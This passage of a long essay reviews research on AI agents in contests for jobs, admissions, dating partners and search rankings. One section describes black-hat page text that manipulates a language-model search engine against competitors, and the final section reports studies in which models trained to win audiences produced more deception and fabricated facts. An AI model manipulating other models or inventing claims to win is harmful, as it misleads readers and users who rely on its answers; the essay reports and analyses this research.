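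On average, ChatGPT helped non-experts slightly more than experts, although the evidence for that difference is fairly weak (p = 0.072). Among writers from non-English-speaking countries, it helped experts more and the evaluators became more accurate, probably because poor English had hidden what these experts knew. An able contestant in that group can gain from AI because the judge can see her ability better, the opposite of what happened to Ana.

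A 4–9% increase in errors is much smaller than the collapse that Spence's theory allows. It is also an average over a particular set of people and tasks, so it is weak evidence of what happens when AI can do nearly all of the work.

### How good the AI has to be

Qiu and colleagues try to work out when a collapse would occur. In their contest, people divide their hours between routine, or "mechanistic", work and creative work. As AI improves, an hour of routine work adds more to everyone's result, regardless of ability, while an hour of creative work still adds more for more capable contestants. Both kinds of work have diminishing returns, and each contestant spends each hour on whichever will add more.

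Suppose the first creative hour adds 3 points for the most able contestant and 1 point for the least able. If AI is so weak that the first mechanistic hour adds less than 1 point, everyone begins with creative work, and more able contestants get better results. If AI improves so much that a mechanistic hour still adds more than 3 points after a contestant has done all the work she thinks worthwhile, nobody does any creative work. Everyone then has the same expected score, and the ranking depends on luck.

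Between these two levels of AI, the least able contestants do only mechanistic work and can't be told apart from one another, while the most able still stand out. The information therefore disappears gradually, starting at the bottom of the ranking. An employer who wants only the best candidate may notice the problem much later than one who wants to avoid the worst.

The upper threshold rises with the ability of the best contestants, so Qiu and colleagues recommend tests that give more weight to creative work, such as diagnosing an unfamiliar system. They also recommend concentrating the prizes at the top. In their model, larger gaps between prizes lead fewer contestants to respond to competition with mechanistic work alone, because the returns to that work diminish. This advice is in tension with Frankel and Kartik's result that higher stakes make actions less informative about what people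 would do naturally. The two models differ in what the extra effort consists of. Bigger prizes help if they lead people to use their expertise, and hurt if they lead people to game the test. An employer would need to know which kind of effort the test rewards before raising the stakes.

The evidence supports only the first part of this theory. In the 28 Kaggle competitions held before ChatGPT, contestants classed as experts did more creative work and scored about 4% higher, as the model predicts for weak AI. But nobody in the data had AI strong enough to test the upper threshold. The threshold also has no natural units, so one cannot look up which commercial model would cross it.

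The measure of expertise is also imperfect, because it is based on the popularity of the code that contestants published. Other users may prefer code that looks inventive, which would by itself produce some of the correlation between expertise and creative work. Only about 3% of the entries had public code. The model also assumes that AI doesn't improve creative work, which becomes less safe to assume as AI gets better at designing solutions.

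### Judges with software of their own

Some employers have responded by changing the test. Qiu and colleagues report that technology and law firms have replaced take-home assignments with live, supervised ones, and that Google is piloting interviews in which candidates repair faulty code with an AI assistant. Google's interviewers assess how well candidates instruct the assistant and check its answers, which is sensible if the job also involves working with AI.

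Other employers use AI to read applications, and the software may be biased. "AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring" (2025), by Jiannan Xu, Gujie Li and Jane Yi Jiang, found that language models favoured résumés they had written over those written by humans, even when the content was of similar quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own résumés. Simple changes aimed at the models' ability to recognise their own writing reduced this bias by more than half.

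These were simulations, and real employers combine such software with other checks. But if the bias exists in practice, it strengthens the prisoner's dilemma. An applicant would need AI just to avoid a penalty for writing like a person, even if it made her letter no better. She would also gain by guessing which model the employer uses, so the screening would clearly reward gaming ability.

AI can also collect information that a letter no longer provides. In "Voice AI in Firms" (2025), Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel studied 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs in the Philippines. A recruitment firm randomly assigned them to an interview with a person, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made the hiring decisions in every case. AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, 18% more people starting work, and 17% more people still in the job after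 a month. When applicants could choose, 78% chose the AI.

This is better evidence than the surveys of recruiters' opinions, because assignment was random and the outcomes include whether hires stayed in the job. It suggests that using AI to judge applicants can restore some of the information lost when applicants use it themselves. But a customer service interview tests something close to the work, so the result may not extend to jobs that involve little talking. Applicants could also weaken this signal by having a second AI suggest answers during the call.

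Trying to detect AI is the most direct response, and it has the most obvious victims. *No recruiting team can talk to thousands of people* (Cawley, 2026) reports a study in which 90% of recruiters admitted to turning away real candidates they had mistaken for AI. That figure doesn't show how many candidates each recruiter wrongly turned away, and it can't include mistakes that recruiters never discovered.

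An example shows why such mistakes are likely. Suppose that ten of 1,000 applicants are fake, and that a check catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real people. It would flag nine fakes and about 50 real applicants. Recruiters who reject everyone it flags would reject more than five real applicants for every fake.

Detecting AI-written text is a different task from detecting a fake person, and it can discriminate against people who aren't native English speakers. "GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers" (2023), by Weixin Liang and colleagues, tested seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for an English-language test. On average the detectors classed more than half of them as AI-written, but they made few mistakes with essays by American schoolchildren. Some detectors have improved since. But even a perfect detector would show only that an applicant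 had used AI, and in Cowgill and colleagues' experiments AI helped reveal the ability of the foreign experts who used it.

### University admissions

An admissions essay resembles a cover letter, but universities have less other evidence about applicants than employers on Freelancer.com do, because school-leavers do not have hundreds of reviews from past customers. Cui and colleagues name college admissions as a setting where other signals may be weaker or absent. Galdin and Silbert cite Mikkel Gandil and Edwin Leuven (2022), who found that written essays play an important role in signalling the quality of applicants.

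Even before AI, application essays did not signal ability alone. AJ Alvero and colleagues (2021) analysed essays from 60,000 applicants to the University of California and found that their content was more closely related to family income than SAT scores were. Richer applicants may have had more to write about, or more help with writing it. If much of the signal came from paid help, making that help cheap destroys less information about ability than it first appears, and removes an advantage that many people thought unfair.

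Surveys suggest that full delegation was uncommon when chatbots were new. About a third of American applicants in 2023–24 told the research organisation foundry10 that they had used AI for their essays, but only about 6% said it had written most of the final draft. Applicants may under-report AI use because colleges might punish it, and both numbers have probably risen since.

The best evidence on whether AI essays are more alike than human ones comes from essays that researchers generated. Kibum Moon, Adam Green and Kostadin Kushlev (2025) compared the range of ideas in 2,200 admissions essays. Each extra human essay added more new ideas to the collection than each extra GPT-4 essay did, and the gap widened as the collection grew. Changing the prompts and settings did not remove the gap. A single AI essay can therefore look original to a reader who hasn't seen many other AI essays.

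Jinsook Lee and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison with essays from 30,000 applicants to a selective American university. They also told the models each applicant's sex, race and location, and whether their parents had gone to college. The essays generated with this information still differed from those by people with the same background, and resembled those generated without it. Neither study covered what applicants submit after editing AI drafts or using AI only for ideas, so both probably overstate how alike real essays have become.

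The studies that found sameness measured something different from Galdin and Silbert, who found that proposals became more varied. Galdin and Silbert measured how closely each proposal fitted its job, and a market where only some people use AI will contain both very close and very loose fits. The essay studies measured how much the content varied among texts that all came from AI. Admissions officers who want to know what is distinctive about an applicant lose more when content is similar than an employer who wants a website fixed.

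Applications through the Common App, the main American application platform, also rose by about 8% in 2024–25, while the number of applicants rose by about 5%. The average applicant therefore sent only about 3% more applications, an increase that could have many causes.

Some universities now give the essay less weight. Duke stopped giving essays a numerical score in 2024, and its dean of admissions said the university could no longer assume an essay reflected the applicant's own writing ability. Admissions officers there still read the essays to learn about the applicant. Giving less weight to a signal that has become easy to produce follows from Spence's theory, but it leaves more weight on grades, activities and recommendations, which also favour people from well-resourced schools.

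Other universities have automated the reading. In the 2025–26 admissions round, Virginia Tech replaced one of the two people who scored each short essay with an AI model, and brought in a second person if the model and the first reader differed by more than two points on a 12-point scale. This saves time and may make scoring more consistent, but it cannot recover information about applicants that their essays no longer contain.

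The California Institute of Technology had an AI voice interview applicants about research projects they had submitted, and staff could review the recordings. Someone who did the research should find the questions much easier than someone who bought the project or had an agent write it up. This restores the difference in difficulty that Spence's signalling theory requires, at least while applicants have to answer alone. A recorded video statement does this less well, because an applicant can read out a script that AI has written.

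Standardised tests also have this property, because a supervised candidate cannot hand the work to an agent. Several selective American universities have started requiring them again, including Dartmouth from 2024 and Princeton from the 2027–28 admissions round. Both universities justified the change by evidence that scores help to predict how students will perform, not by the spread of AI. The return to testing began with MIT in 2022, after the pandemic had interrupted it and months before ChatGPT came out.

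Requiring a test helps applicants whose ability shows in the score and hurts those who test badly or cannot afford preparation. It also moves the competition from essays to test coaching, and applicants may use the time an agent saved them to take practice tests.

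## Dating: a contest that is only partly about rank

Employers with similar jobs to fill mostly want the same applicants. Daters agree less about who is desirable, and where their tastes differ, one person can find a better partner without leaving anyone else with a worse one. If agents only make their users look better, their effects may still cancel out, but an agent that finds the right person could benefit both members of a couple.

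### Three women and three men

Ana, Cara and Eve are each looking for a man, and Ben, Dan and Finn are each looking for a woman. Each of them gets 3 points for ending up with their favourite, 2 for their second choice and 1 for their last choice.

Suppose that preferences are *shared*. All the women like Ben best, then Dan, then Finn, and all the men like Ana best, then Cara, then Eve. However they pair up, one woman gets Ben, one gets Dan and one gets Finn, so the women's points total 6, and so do the men's. Without agents, Ana pairs with Ben, Cara with Dan and Eve with Finn. If an agent makes Finn look better than the other two men, he may end up with Ana and gain 2 points, but Ben then settles for Cara and Dan for Eve, so they lose 1 point each. If all three men have equally good agents, the original couples form again, and the men have paid for agents that gained them nothing.

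Now suppose that preferences are *individual*, as in the table below. Each number is how much each member of a couple would value the match.

| | Ben | Dan | Finn |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana** | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **Cara** | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| **Eve** | 2 | 1 | 3 |

If the six pair up at random, they get 2 points each on average. If they all find their favourites, they get 3. Ana also doesn't harm the others by using an agent to find Ben. Even if the remaining four pair up at random, they now average 2.25 points instead of 2, because Ana and Ben, who suited them less well, are no longer in the pool.

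The number of couples isn't fixed, unlike the number of jobs. Even when everyone agrees on who is desirable, Eve and Finn both gain from an agent that introduces them if they would otherwise have stayed single.

### How much daters agree

Real dating preferences are only partly about rank. Elizabeth Bruch and Mark Newman (2018) studied messages on a dating site in four American cities and measured people's desirability by who wrote to them. Both men and women pursued partners who were on average about 25% more desirable than themselves. One woman in New York received 1,504 messages in a month, long before people had AI agents.

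Samantha Joel, Paul Eastwick and Eli Finkel (2017) tried to separate the two kinds of preference. People at speed-dating events answered more than 100 questions about their traits and tastes, then met one another for four minutes each. Machine learning could use the answers to predict between 7% and 27% of the variation in how much people in general desired someone, but not who would especially like whom. Individual preferences may still matter a great deal, but if they are this hard to predict before people meet, a matchmaking program will predict popularity more easily than compatibility.

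An agent that follows average tastes could therefore make dating more of a contest for rank. *From Preference to Reciprocity* (2026) simulated partner choice with language models. The male agents' ratings of possible partners depended most on appearance, and the female agents' ratings depended most on housing, income and education. The researchers had prompted the agents with preferences, so this is not independent evidence about people. But agents like these would send many of their principals after the same few partners.

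### Liang's AI clones

The economist Annie Liang's *Artificial Intelligence Clones* (2025) models a search for compatible people by agents that know their principals imperfectly. A personality is a point in a space with a dimension for each attribute, such as punctuality or style of humour. Ana is at the centre, everyone else is within a distance of 1, and she wants the person closest to her. She can meet a few people herself and judge them correctly, or she can join a platform that compares an AI "clone" of her with clones of any number of other people. Each clone is its principal's personality plus a random error.

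With a single attribute, the closest of m people Ana meets is on average 1/(m + 1) away from her. On a platform with unlimited candidates, she can find somebody whose clone matches hers exactly, but errors in the two clones may hide a real difference between her and that person. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.05, that difference averages about 0.056, and adding candidates doesn't reduce it. If she instead meets 17 people, the closest is on average 1/18 away, which is slightly less.

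Liang proves that some finite number of meetings always beats searching an unlimited pool of clones, however many attributes there are. With enough attributes, two meetings suffice. In a simulation with larger errors, two meetings beat a search over 10,000 clones once personality had about 150 attributes. With far fewer attributes, the clone search did better.

The clones fail because each attribute adds another error, and with many attributes nearly everybody is about equally far from Ana, so the errors outweigh the small differences between candidates. Because those differences are small, meeting two people also helps her little more than meeting one. The theorem is therefore a good reason to doubt the value of an enormous pool, but a poor reason to stop after two dates. With k attributes, a random person is on average k/(k + 1) away, and the better of two people is closer by only k/((2k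 + 1)(k + 1)). For 150 attributes, the distances are 0.993 and 0.990.

Its relevance depends on how many attributes matter and whether a few of them predict the rest. For any fixed number of attributes, more accurate clones would also bring Ana's match on an unlimited platform closer to her, with the distance approaching zero as the errors disappear. In practice, people would probably use AI to choose whom to meet and then judge for themselves. Liang conjectures, but does not prove, that with many attributes Ana would do better to meet one extra person at random than to let the platform pick her dates.

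Rank matters again in an extension of the model where some people share more data and so have more accurate clones. If Ana shares more, the platform is more likely to match her with someone else who does, although people who share less are just as compatible on average. With enough attributes, such a match becomes almost certain. Daters would then have a reason to compete by giving up their privacy. The extra data would also improve the matches, so this race would not be pure waste.

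Current simulations predict attraction only modestly well. In *Love First, Know Later*, Shang, Yan and Liu (2025) had language models play the participants in a speed-dating study and rate the simulated dates. Given one real pair who had matched and one who hadn't, the best version rated the matched pair higher about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method that involves no simulation, was right 61% of the time. The models had only sparse questionnaires to work from, and a service that interviews its users at length might do better.

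### Whether congestion would erase the gain

In Liang's main model, Ana searches alone and nobody can turn her down. Searching with clones beats meeting a few people when personality has few dimensions, but the crowding that Hadfield and Koh ask about might erase that advantage if agents searched for everyone. Hadfield and Koh distinguish between a platform where clones can compare everybody with almost no effort and agents that search the outside world for the people they represent.

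The examples with six people suggest that congestion depends on how much daters' preferences agree. If the three men have the same preferences, all their agents write to Ana, but if their preferences differ, each agent writes to a different woman and there is no congestion. Comparing clones inside a computer takes none of the daters' time, so congestion becomes a problem only when people have to read, reply or meet. Liang expects that letting the other person refuse would favour meeting in person, because each possible partner on a platform is also considering many more candidates.

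A platform could also limit the crowding by deciding who meets whom. *Stable Matching with Interviews* (2025) models people who learn how much they like each other only when they meet. With n people on each side, meeting everyone would take n meetings per person. If the meetings are well chosen, the number each person needs grows much more slowly than n. These meetings are enough to find a stable matching, in which no two people would both rather be with each other than with their assigned partners, given what they know. This requires people to follow the platform's plan, but an agent working for one dater has no reason to limit its approaches.

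### What the apps offer

Some new tools mainly help users present themselves. Tinder is testing one that scans the photos on a user's phone, with permission, and picks the strongest for a profile, according to Observer's *Tinder CTO Says Top Engineers Spend $15,000 a Month on A.I. Tokens* (2026). Hinge suggests conversation starters. Tinder's chief technology officer, Vinay Kuruvila, thinks many men choose photos that put women off. Better photos could therefore help women see whom they might like, but if they only make every man more attractive, no man gains an advantage over the others.

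Other tools look for compatible people. Bumble's Dates chats privately with each member about values and relationship goals, then notifies pairs it rates as compatible and explains why they match. It does not write their messages, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bumble launches AI matchmaker to address widespread dating app burnout* (2026). Grindr's Edge, which recommends dates, costs $120 a month, while most dating app add-ons cost $15 to $50, according to Marketplace's *Dating apps are refocusing in hopes of regaining users* (2026).

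There is little evidence on whether any of this leads to better relationships. Marie Lansley, who tried the matchmaking app Known, told the Los Angeles Times that her match wasn't her type and that she didn't want to pay $15 to meet him. Companies have far more data, but they publish measures of activity. One of Tinder's main measures is "Sparks", conversations that have gone back and forth six times. Match Group (2026), which owns Tinder and Hinge, reported that in the third quarter of 2026 Sparks had their strongest year-on-year performance since it began tracking them. Sparks may be a reasonable sign of interest while people write their own messages, but two bots like those in Grindr's pilot could produce one in seconds. The most useful evidence would come from an experiment that gave agents to some daters at random and followed them and the people they contacted for a year or more. No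 such experiment appears to be public.

### Sending an agent and receiving one

The best data on attitudes come from a survey of 2,617 users of the dating platform Fledge.Love, most of whom answered in Russian. *Delegation Asymmetry in Agentic Recommender Systems* (Leshchikova, Zaytsev and colleagues, 2026) analyses their reactions to mock-ups of an agent that would chat with their matches. It estimates that 38% of users wanted to try such an agent, but only 12% would engage with somebody else's. Counting a "might" as half a yes raises the figures to 50% and 26%. Comparing each person's two answers shows that 41% were keener on sending an agent than on dealing with one, while 2% were keener on dealing with one.

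If users contacted one another at random, between 4% and 13% of contacts would be from a sender using an agent to a recipient who engages with it. Men's agents would do worse than women's. On the stricter count, 8.4% of women would engage with a man's agent, and 13.4% of men with a woman's. Requiring senders to be willing to deal with other people's agents would exclude about 65% of likely senders.

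These answers resemble part of a prisoner's dilemma, since many people want to send what few want to receive. But the survey did not ask whether users would prefer a platform where everyone has an agent to one where nobody does, so it cannot show whether there is a dilemma. It also measured only what people said about a mock-up on one platform, and it worded the questions about sending and receiving differently. Two of the four authors work for a company, Fleamily, although the results would do little to promote dating agents.

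People were much more comfortable with AI that doesn't take part in the conversation. In a separate survey of 2,894 users, about 79% of those who gave a rating were interested in AI summaries of profiles, and 62% in tips for messaging a match. Leshchikova and colleagues also cite evidence that more than a quarter of American singles have used AI in dating. That figure covers everything from choosing a photo to delegating a conversation, so it is weak evidence of how common agents are.

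### Messages that no longer show interest

An employer can learn something about ability from a cover letter, but the recipient of a first message mainly learns that somebody chose her. Suppose that, in the example with individual preferences, the men know whom they would like but the women can't tell from the men's profiles. If each man has time to write only one message, he writes to his favourite, and everyone can end up with 3 points. If the men's agents write equally warm messages to all three women, the women learn nothing from them. If the women then choose at random and the six pair up accordingly, everyone is back to 2 points on average. In an experiment on a Korean dating site, people were more likely to accept an invitation that came with one of the sender's few virtual roses, which fits the idea that a sign of interest is more believable when the sender has few to give.

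People can also use AI to fake shared interests. In CNN's *AI enters the chaotic world of online dating*, Kylee Baxa, a New Yorker whose profile mentions the science-fiction series *The 100*, says several dates admitted using AI to learn about the show without having watched it. Mentioning the show had been an easy way to find people with the same taste, but it works less well if anyone can pretend to share it. Leshchikova and colleagues cite experiments in which readers trusted profiles less when they suspected AI had written them, so suspicion may also hurt people who write their own.

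### Disappointment on meeting

Daters, unlike some employers, normally meet several times before committing, which limits what a flattering agent can achieve. It may get Finn a first date with Ana, but he has to get the second one himself. If he can't, both have lost an evening that she could have spent with someone more suitable. Kathryn Coduto, a media researcher at Boston University, told CNN that she worries about people who have a great interaction and then find out it was with an AI.

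People misrepresented themselves before they had AI. Maia Haworth, a Hinge user in Chicago, told Marketplace about a man who was shorter than he claimed and didn't have the job listed on his profile. An AI with enough information about the person it represents could describe him more accurately than he would. Whether agents have increased the number of disappointing dates is unknown, because the apps do not publish how often people find that a date differs from his profile or messages.

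### Leaving the apps

When a dater leaves an app, her rivals' chances improve, just as the remaining applicants' chances do when someone gives up on a job. But the people who might have liked her also have one fewer person to meet. If unwanted messages from agents drive away the users who already receive the most, the senders may lose out too.

Many people are already tired of dating apps. The Daily Upside's *Where Is the Love?* (2026) cites a Forbes Health survey in which 79% of Gen Z and 80% of millennials reported burnout. Marketplace reports that the apps' global revenue fell for the first time in 2025. KSL's *Bumble swipes right on $1.3 billion go-private deal* reports that Bumble's paying users fell by 16.4% to 3.2 million in the second quarter of 2026.

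AI is unlikely to have started this decline. Match Group reports that Tinder's daily users grew year on year in September 2026 for the first time in three and a half years, so the fall must have begun by early 2023, only months after ChatGPT came out. Business Standard's *Would you trust AI to help find 'the one'?* links falling use to swiping fatigue, safety concerns, racism and sexism. Hinge, which offers AI conversation starters, has kept growing, but this doesn't show that AI attracts people. Tinder and Hinge changed much else at the same time, and Match Group's paying users still fell in the quarter when Tinder's daily use recovered, according to StockStory's *Match Group’s (NASDAQ:MTCH) Q3 2026 earnings results* (2026).

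## Attention: ranking contests among AI-written pages and messages

Two daters can both gain from a better match, but only one website can come first in a list of search results. Suppose Ana and Ben each run a home-repair website with a page on fixing a dripping tap. The page that the search engine ranks higher gets most of the readers. Better pages might persuade more people to fix their own taps, so total attention can grow a little, but the top position in any one search is still a positional prize.

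### How a page gets into an AI-generated answer

A traditional search engine shows a list of links, and website owners have long adapted their pages to rank higher in it, a practice called search engine optimisation (SEO). A conversational search engine, such as Perplexity or ChatGPT's search function, first retrieves pages that seem relevant. A language model then reads them, writes an answer and cites some of them as sources.

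Ana can compete at either step. She can try to get the engine to retrieve her page and put it near the top of what the model reads, which is ordinary SEO. She can also rewrite the page so that the model picks it over the others it has read, perhaps by adding statistics and quotations, adopting a more confident tone or putting a summary at the top. Researchers call this second approach *conversational SEO* or *generative engine optimisation*. An AI agent can rewrite a whole website this way, so both Ana and Ben can do it with little effort.

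### What happens as more pages use the same method

Most early tests of these methods changed one page and left its rivals alone. *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) also varied the share of competing pages that used a method. It contains more than 1,900 queries and 16,000 documents in six domains. In three of them (shopping, video games and books), the engine reads up to ten product descriptions and recommends the best five. In the other three (general web questions, news and debates), it answers a question and cites its sources. The benchmark measures success by how many places earlier the engine cites a page after the rewrite.

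GPT-4o mini rewrote the pages and, in the main experiment, also acted as the search engine. Some methods changed the tone or simplified the language, and others added statistics, quotations or references. The most successful method put a structured summary of the page at the top. Only three of the 54 combinations of method and domain produced a statistically significant improvement: the summary in shopping, the summary in video games, and a combination of several changes in shopping. Even in shopping, the summary left 61% of pages where they were, moved 26.2% up and 12.8% down.

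Moving a page to the top of what the model read had a much larger effect:

| Domain | Average gain from adding a summary | Average gain from the model reading the page first |
|---|---|---|
| **Shopping** | 0.36 places | 2.77 places |
| **Video games** | 0.24 | 1.89 |
| **Books** | 0.14 | 1.60 |
| **Web questions** | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| **News** | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| **Debates** | 0.15 | 1.54 |

The researchers moved the page directly, which a website owner can't do. The last column therefore shows what successful SEO would be worth, but not how hard it is to achieve.

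When Claude 3.5 Haiku acted as the search engine, none of the rewriting methods gave a significant gain, and in shopping each of them moved pages down on average. GPT-4o mini may simply have ranked its own writing higher, much as the résumé-screening models did. If so, a page owner who optimises for one engine could lose readers on another.

Puerto and colleagues then tested the two best methods in the two domains where they worked best, raising the number of adopters from one of ten pages to all ten. The first adopter gained most. The average gain fell steadily as more pages adopted the method, and approached zero when all ten used it.

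The average gain is zero at full adoption largely because of arithmetic. When ten pages share ten places, their average place is 5.5 whatever they do, so even an excellent method would bring no average gain once everyone used it. (This is only approximate in shopping, where the engine named five products out of ten.) The gains at partial adoption are more informative. Suppose optimising a page gains it an average of 0.04 places for each unoptimised rival. With nine such rivals, the first adopter gains 0.36 places, as in the shopping data.

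| Pages that optimise | Each of them gains | Each of the others loses |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.36 places | 0.04 places |
| **5** | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| **9** | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| **10** | 0 | |

Puerto and colleagues describe the early adopters' advantage as disappearing over time. That is true compared with a world where nobody optimises, but Ana can't choose that world. Optimising takes her from 0 to a gain of 0.36 places if none of her nine rivals does it, and from a loss of 0.36 to 0 if they all do. The benefit is the same 0.36 places at every adoption rate in between, so contestants have no reason to stop even when everyone optimises and nobody is ahead of where they started. The contest is a prisoner's dilemma if optimising takes some money or effort, but less than 0.36 places are worth. If an agent can rewrite a page with almost no money or effort, the contest is still a prisoner's dilemma,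 but contestants lose very little.

### When both pages try to manipulate the model

*White-hat* optimisation means rewriting a page to make it clearer or more persuasive. *Black-hat* optimisation uses text meant to manipulate the language model, for example to bias it against a competitor. Puerto and colleagues report that "Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models" (Fredrik Nestaas, Edoardo Debenedetti and Florian Tramèr, 2025) studied black-hat text using 50 web pages about invented cameras, books and news, and found a prisoner's dilemma.

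If all the owners rewrite their pages honestly, the pages can't all fall in the ranking, because one has to come first. The owners can all end up worse off only because of what they spend on rewriting. Manipulation can also reduce the total number of recommendations, since an engine might recommend neither of two manipulative pages. The invented numbers below illustrate such a dilemma. Each cell shows how many of the engine's answers, out of 100, recommend Ana's product, followed by how many recommend Ben's.

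| | Ben's page is honest | Ben's page manipulates |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana's page is honest** | 50, 50 | 10, 80 |
| **Ana's page manipulates** | 80, 10 | 30, 30 |

Ana gets more recommendations if she uses manipulative text, whether or not Ben does. But if both use it, 40 answers out of 100 recommend neither of them, so both end up worse off than if neither had, even if manipulation is free. If developers make the engine's models ignore manipulative text, Ana and Ben no longer have a reason to use it, and the dilemma disappears.

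### Better methods against older ones

Once everyone has a method and it no longer brings an advantage, people have a reason to look for a better one. *Beyond the Vacuum* (Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that takes competing pages into account. The researchers listed 15 kinds of change to a page, such as adding statistics or making the text more concise, which gives 32,768 possible combinations. A search program tried different combinations on one page in each of thousands of five-page sets and recorded how visible that page became. The researchers then used the results to train a small language model that reads all five pages and recommends a combination for one of them.

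Their main measure of visibility counts the words in the answer that are based on a page, giving more weight to earlier sentences. Without any optimisation, a page scored about 20, an equal share of 100 points among five pages. With the new method it scored 32.6. Puerto and colleagues point out that a page can get more words in an answer without being cited earlier, so these larger gains don't contradict the smaller ones they found.

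Sourirajan and colleagues also varied how many of the four rival pages were optimised, from none to all four. Averaged over these cases, a page that nobody had rewritten scored 18.0, so doing nothing hurt a page more as more rivals optimised. Pages that used one simple method scored below 20 when all four rivals had optimised, which is worse than if nobody had optimised at all. Pages that used the new method lost only 11.4% of their score.

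The rivals used only older methods or random combinations of changes, so the experiment shows the advantage of being the only one with the best agent, rather than an escape from the race. If all five pages had used the new method and the scores still added up to about 100, the average would have been about 20 again.

Much the same is true of *RLRF* (Mordo, Dekel and colleagues, 2025), which trained agents for repeated ranking competitions. All the agents started with the same short document and revised it after each round, knowing only how the pages ranked. The researchers collected pairs of documents that had come first and last, and trained a language model to write more like the first and less like the last. In one version the pairs came from simulated contests, so the model could also learn from what its opponents did. The trained agents consistently beat agents that had only received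 instructions, and the advantage carried over to ranking systems they had not trained with. As in the earlier experiment, the opponents in the main comparisons were untrained. Both experiments show that the first publisher to get a better agent gains from it, which is the incentive that drives an arms race, but they don't show how far real publishers act on that incentive.

### Whether publishers ever stop rewriting

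How long the rewriting continues may depend on how the engine shares out attention. Dekel, Madmon and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems*, represent each document as a point in space. Publishers move their points to get closer to the engine's answer, which itself shifts with the documents. Publisher i's payoff is

uᵢ = rᵢ − λᵢdᵢ

Here rᵢ is the publisher's share of the credit in the answer, dᵢ is how far her published document is from the one she originally wanted to publish, and λᵢ is how much she minds each unit of distance. The shares add up to 1, so the publishers' combined payoff is 1 minus the total penalty for their changes. In this model, the combined payoff is therefore highest when nobody changes anything, even though an individual publisher may gain from rewriting.

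In the simulations, five publishers took turns making any change that improved their payoff. When the engine gave all the credit to the closest document, the publishers almost never settled. A publisher who is slightly behind gets nothing under this rule, and may take everything by moving slightly closer. The publishers did settle under two other rules, which reduced a document's share gradually with distance, when the engine drew on all five documents. They settled less often when it drew on only some of them, as real engines do on the open web. These results fit the earlier point about decisiveness. Dekel and colleagues prove that even one of the gradual rules can produce endless rewriting if it rewards small differences strongly enough.

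The winner-takes-all rule was also the worst for publishers, because it pushed them into the most drastic changes. It was usually the best for readers, because both the answers and the cited sources were more relevant. The exception was that the answers were less relevant than under the gentler rules when the engine relied entirely on the publishers' documents. A designer who wants publishers to make less drastic changes may therefore have to accept less relevant answers. The size of this trade-off in practice is unknown, since the model simplifies documents to points on a plane and its publishers always know exactly which changes will benefit them.

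### What readers gain and lose

Readers benefit from the race if it produces better pages. *CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it does by letting pages adapt to the same ranking system for 20 rounds, using 20 queries from each domain in C-SEO Bench. In each round, one language model ranked the pages. A statistical model then considered 25 features, such as length, readability and the density of statistics, and identified the five that best distinguished the top 10% of pages. A second language model rewrote about 29% of the remaining pages to have more of those five features, with instructions not to change the facts. At intervals, a third language model scored every page for accuracy, completeness and usefulness.

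At the start, pages that resembled the winners tended to be slightly better than others, but this connection weakened in all six domains. For web questions, the correlation between resembling a winner and being good was already weak at 0.202, and it fell to 0.095. When the researchers had pages imitate randomly chosen features instead, the decline disappeared in shopping and debates and was about a third as large in news. So most of the decline seems to have come from trying to rank higher, rather than from rewriting itself.

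Page quality barely changed in several domains and rose in shopping, so there was no consistent decline. The pages also hardly became more alike, although the experiment's full name includes the phrase "content homogenization". Answers written from the pages were about as good as before in most domains, but for web questions they covered about 15 percentage points less of a checklist of relevant aspects. With 20 queries per domain, that drop could be a peculiarity of the sample. The clearer loss is that a high rank became a poorer guide to quality, which matters most to readers who look only at the first result. Search companies can change their ranking systems in response, but Gao and colleagues kept theirs fixed.

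The method of Sourirajan and colleagues had a more worrying effect. After the rewrite, a language model's rating of how well answers covered the key points rose from 6.60 to 7.48. But the score for faithfulness to the original page fell from 8.29 to 4.90, the lowest of the methods they compared on this measure. They reply that any departure from the source lowers this score, so a true fact added by the agent reduces it as much as an invented one. This objection is fair, but readers still can't tell which additions are true. Some are probably false. An audit of 3,472 rewrites in CHASE found fabrication in 3.4% of them, although the instructions forbade it and no reward encouraged it.

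### From wasted effort to deception

Training a model to win could make it invent facts more often. El and Zou (2025) tested this in *Moloch's Bargain* with sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain?"* traces the name to a 2014 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, who used Moloch, an ancient god said to demand child sacrifice, to stand for systems that everyone hates but keeps going.

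El and Zou used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each product, candidate or news article, a model wrote two texts from a factual description it was told to stay true to. GPT-4o mini then played 20 audience members, who each chose the text they preferred. In the first training method, El and Zou trained the model on the text the majority chose. In the second, which they call text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. They then compared the trained and untrained models on 1,024 new descriptions per task, and had GPT-4o check each text for deception and other harmful content.

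The paper's summary reports that sales rose by 6.3% while deceptive marketing rose by 14.0%. In elections, vote share rose by 4.9% and disinformation by 22.3%. On social media, engagement rose by 7.5% and disinformation by 188.6%.

The first number in each pair is how many percentage points above an even split the trained model scored. A 6.3% rise in sales means that the simulated customers chose the trained model's pitch 56.3% of the time and the untrained model's pitch 43.7% of the time. They always bought one of the two products, so total sales did not change. The first two pairs also combine results from different training runs. In the first, the 6.3% comes from Llama trained with the first method and the 14.0% from Llama trained with text feedback. In the second, the 4.9% comes from Llama and the 22.3% from Qwen. The table pairs results from the same training run, all from models trained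 with text feedback.

| | Wins against the untrained model | Deceptive texts before training | Deceptive texts after training | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sales (Llama)** | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% | 14.0% |
| **Elections (Llama)** | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% | 26.2% |
| **Social media (Qwen)** | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% | 188.6% |

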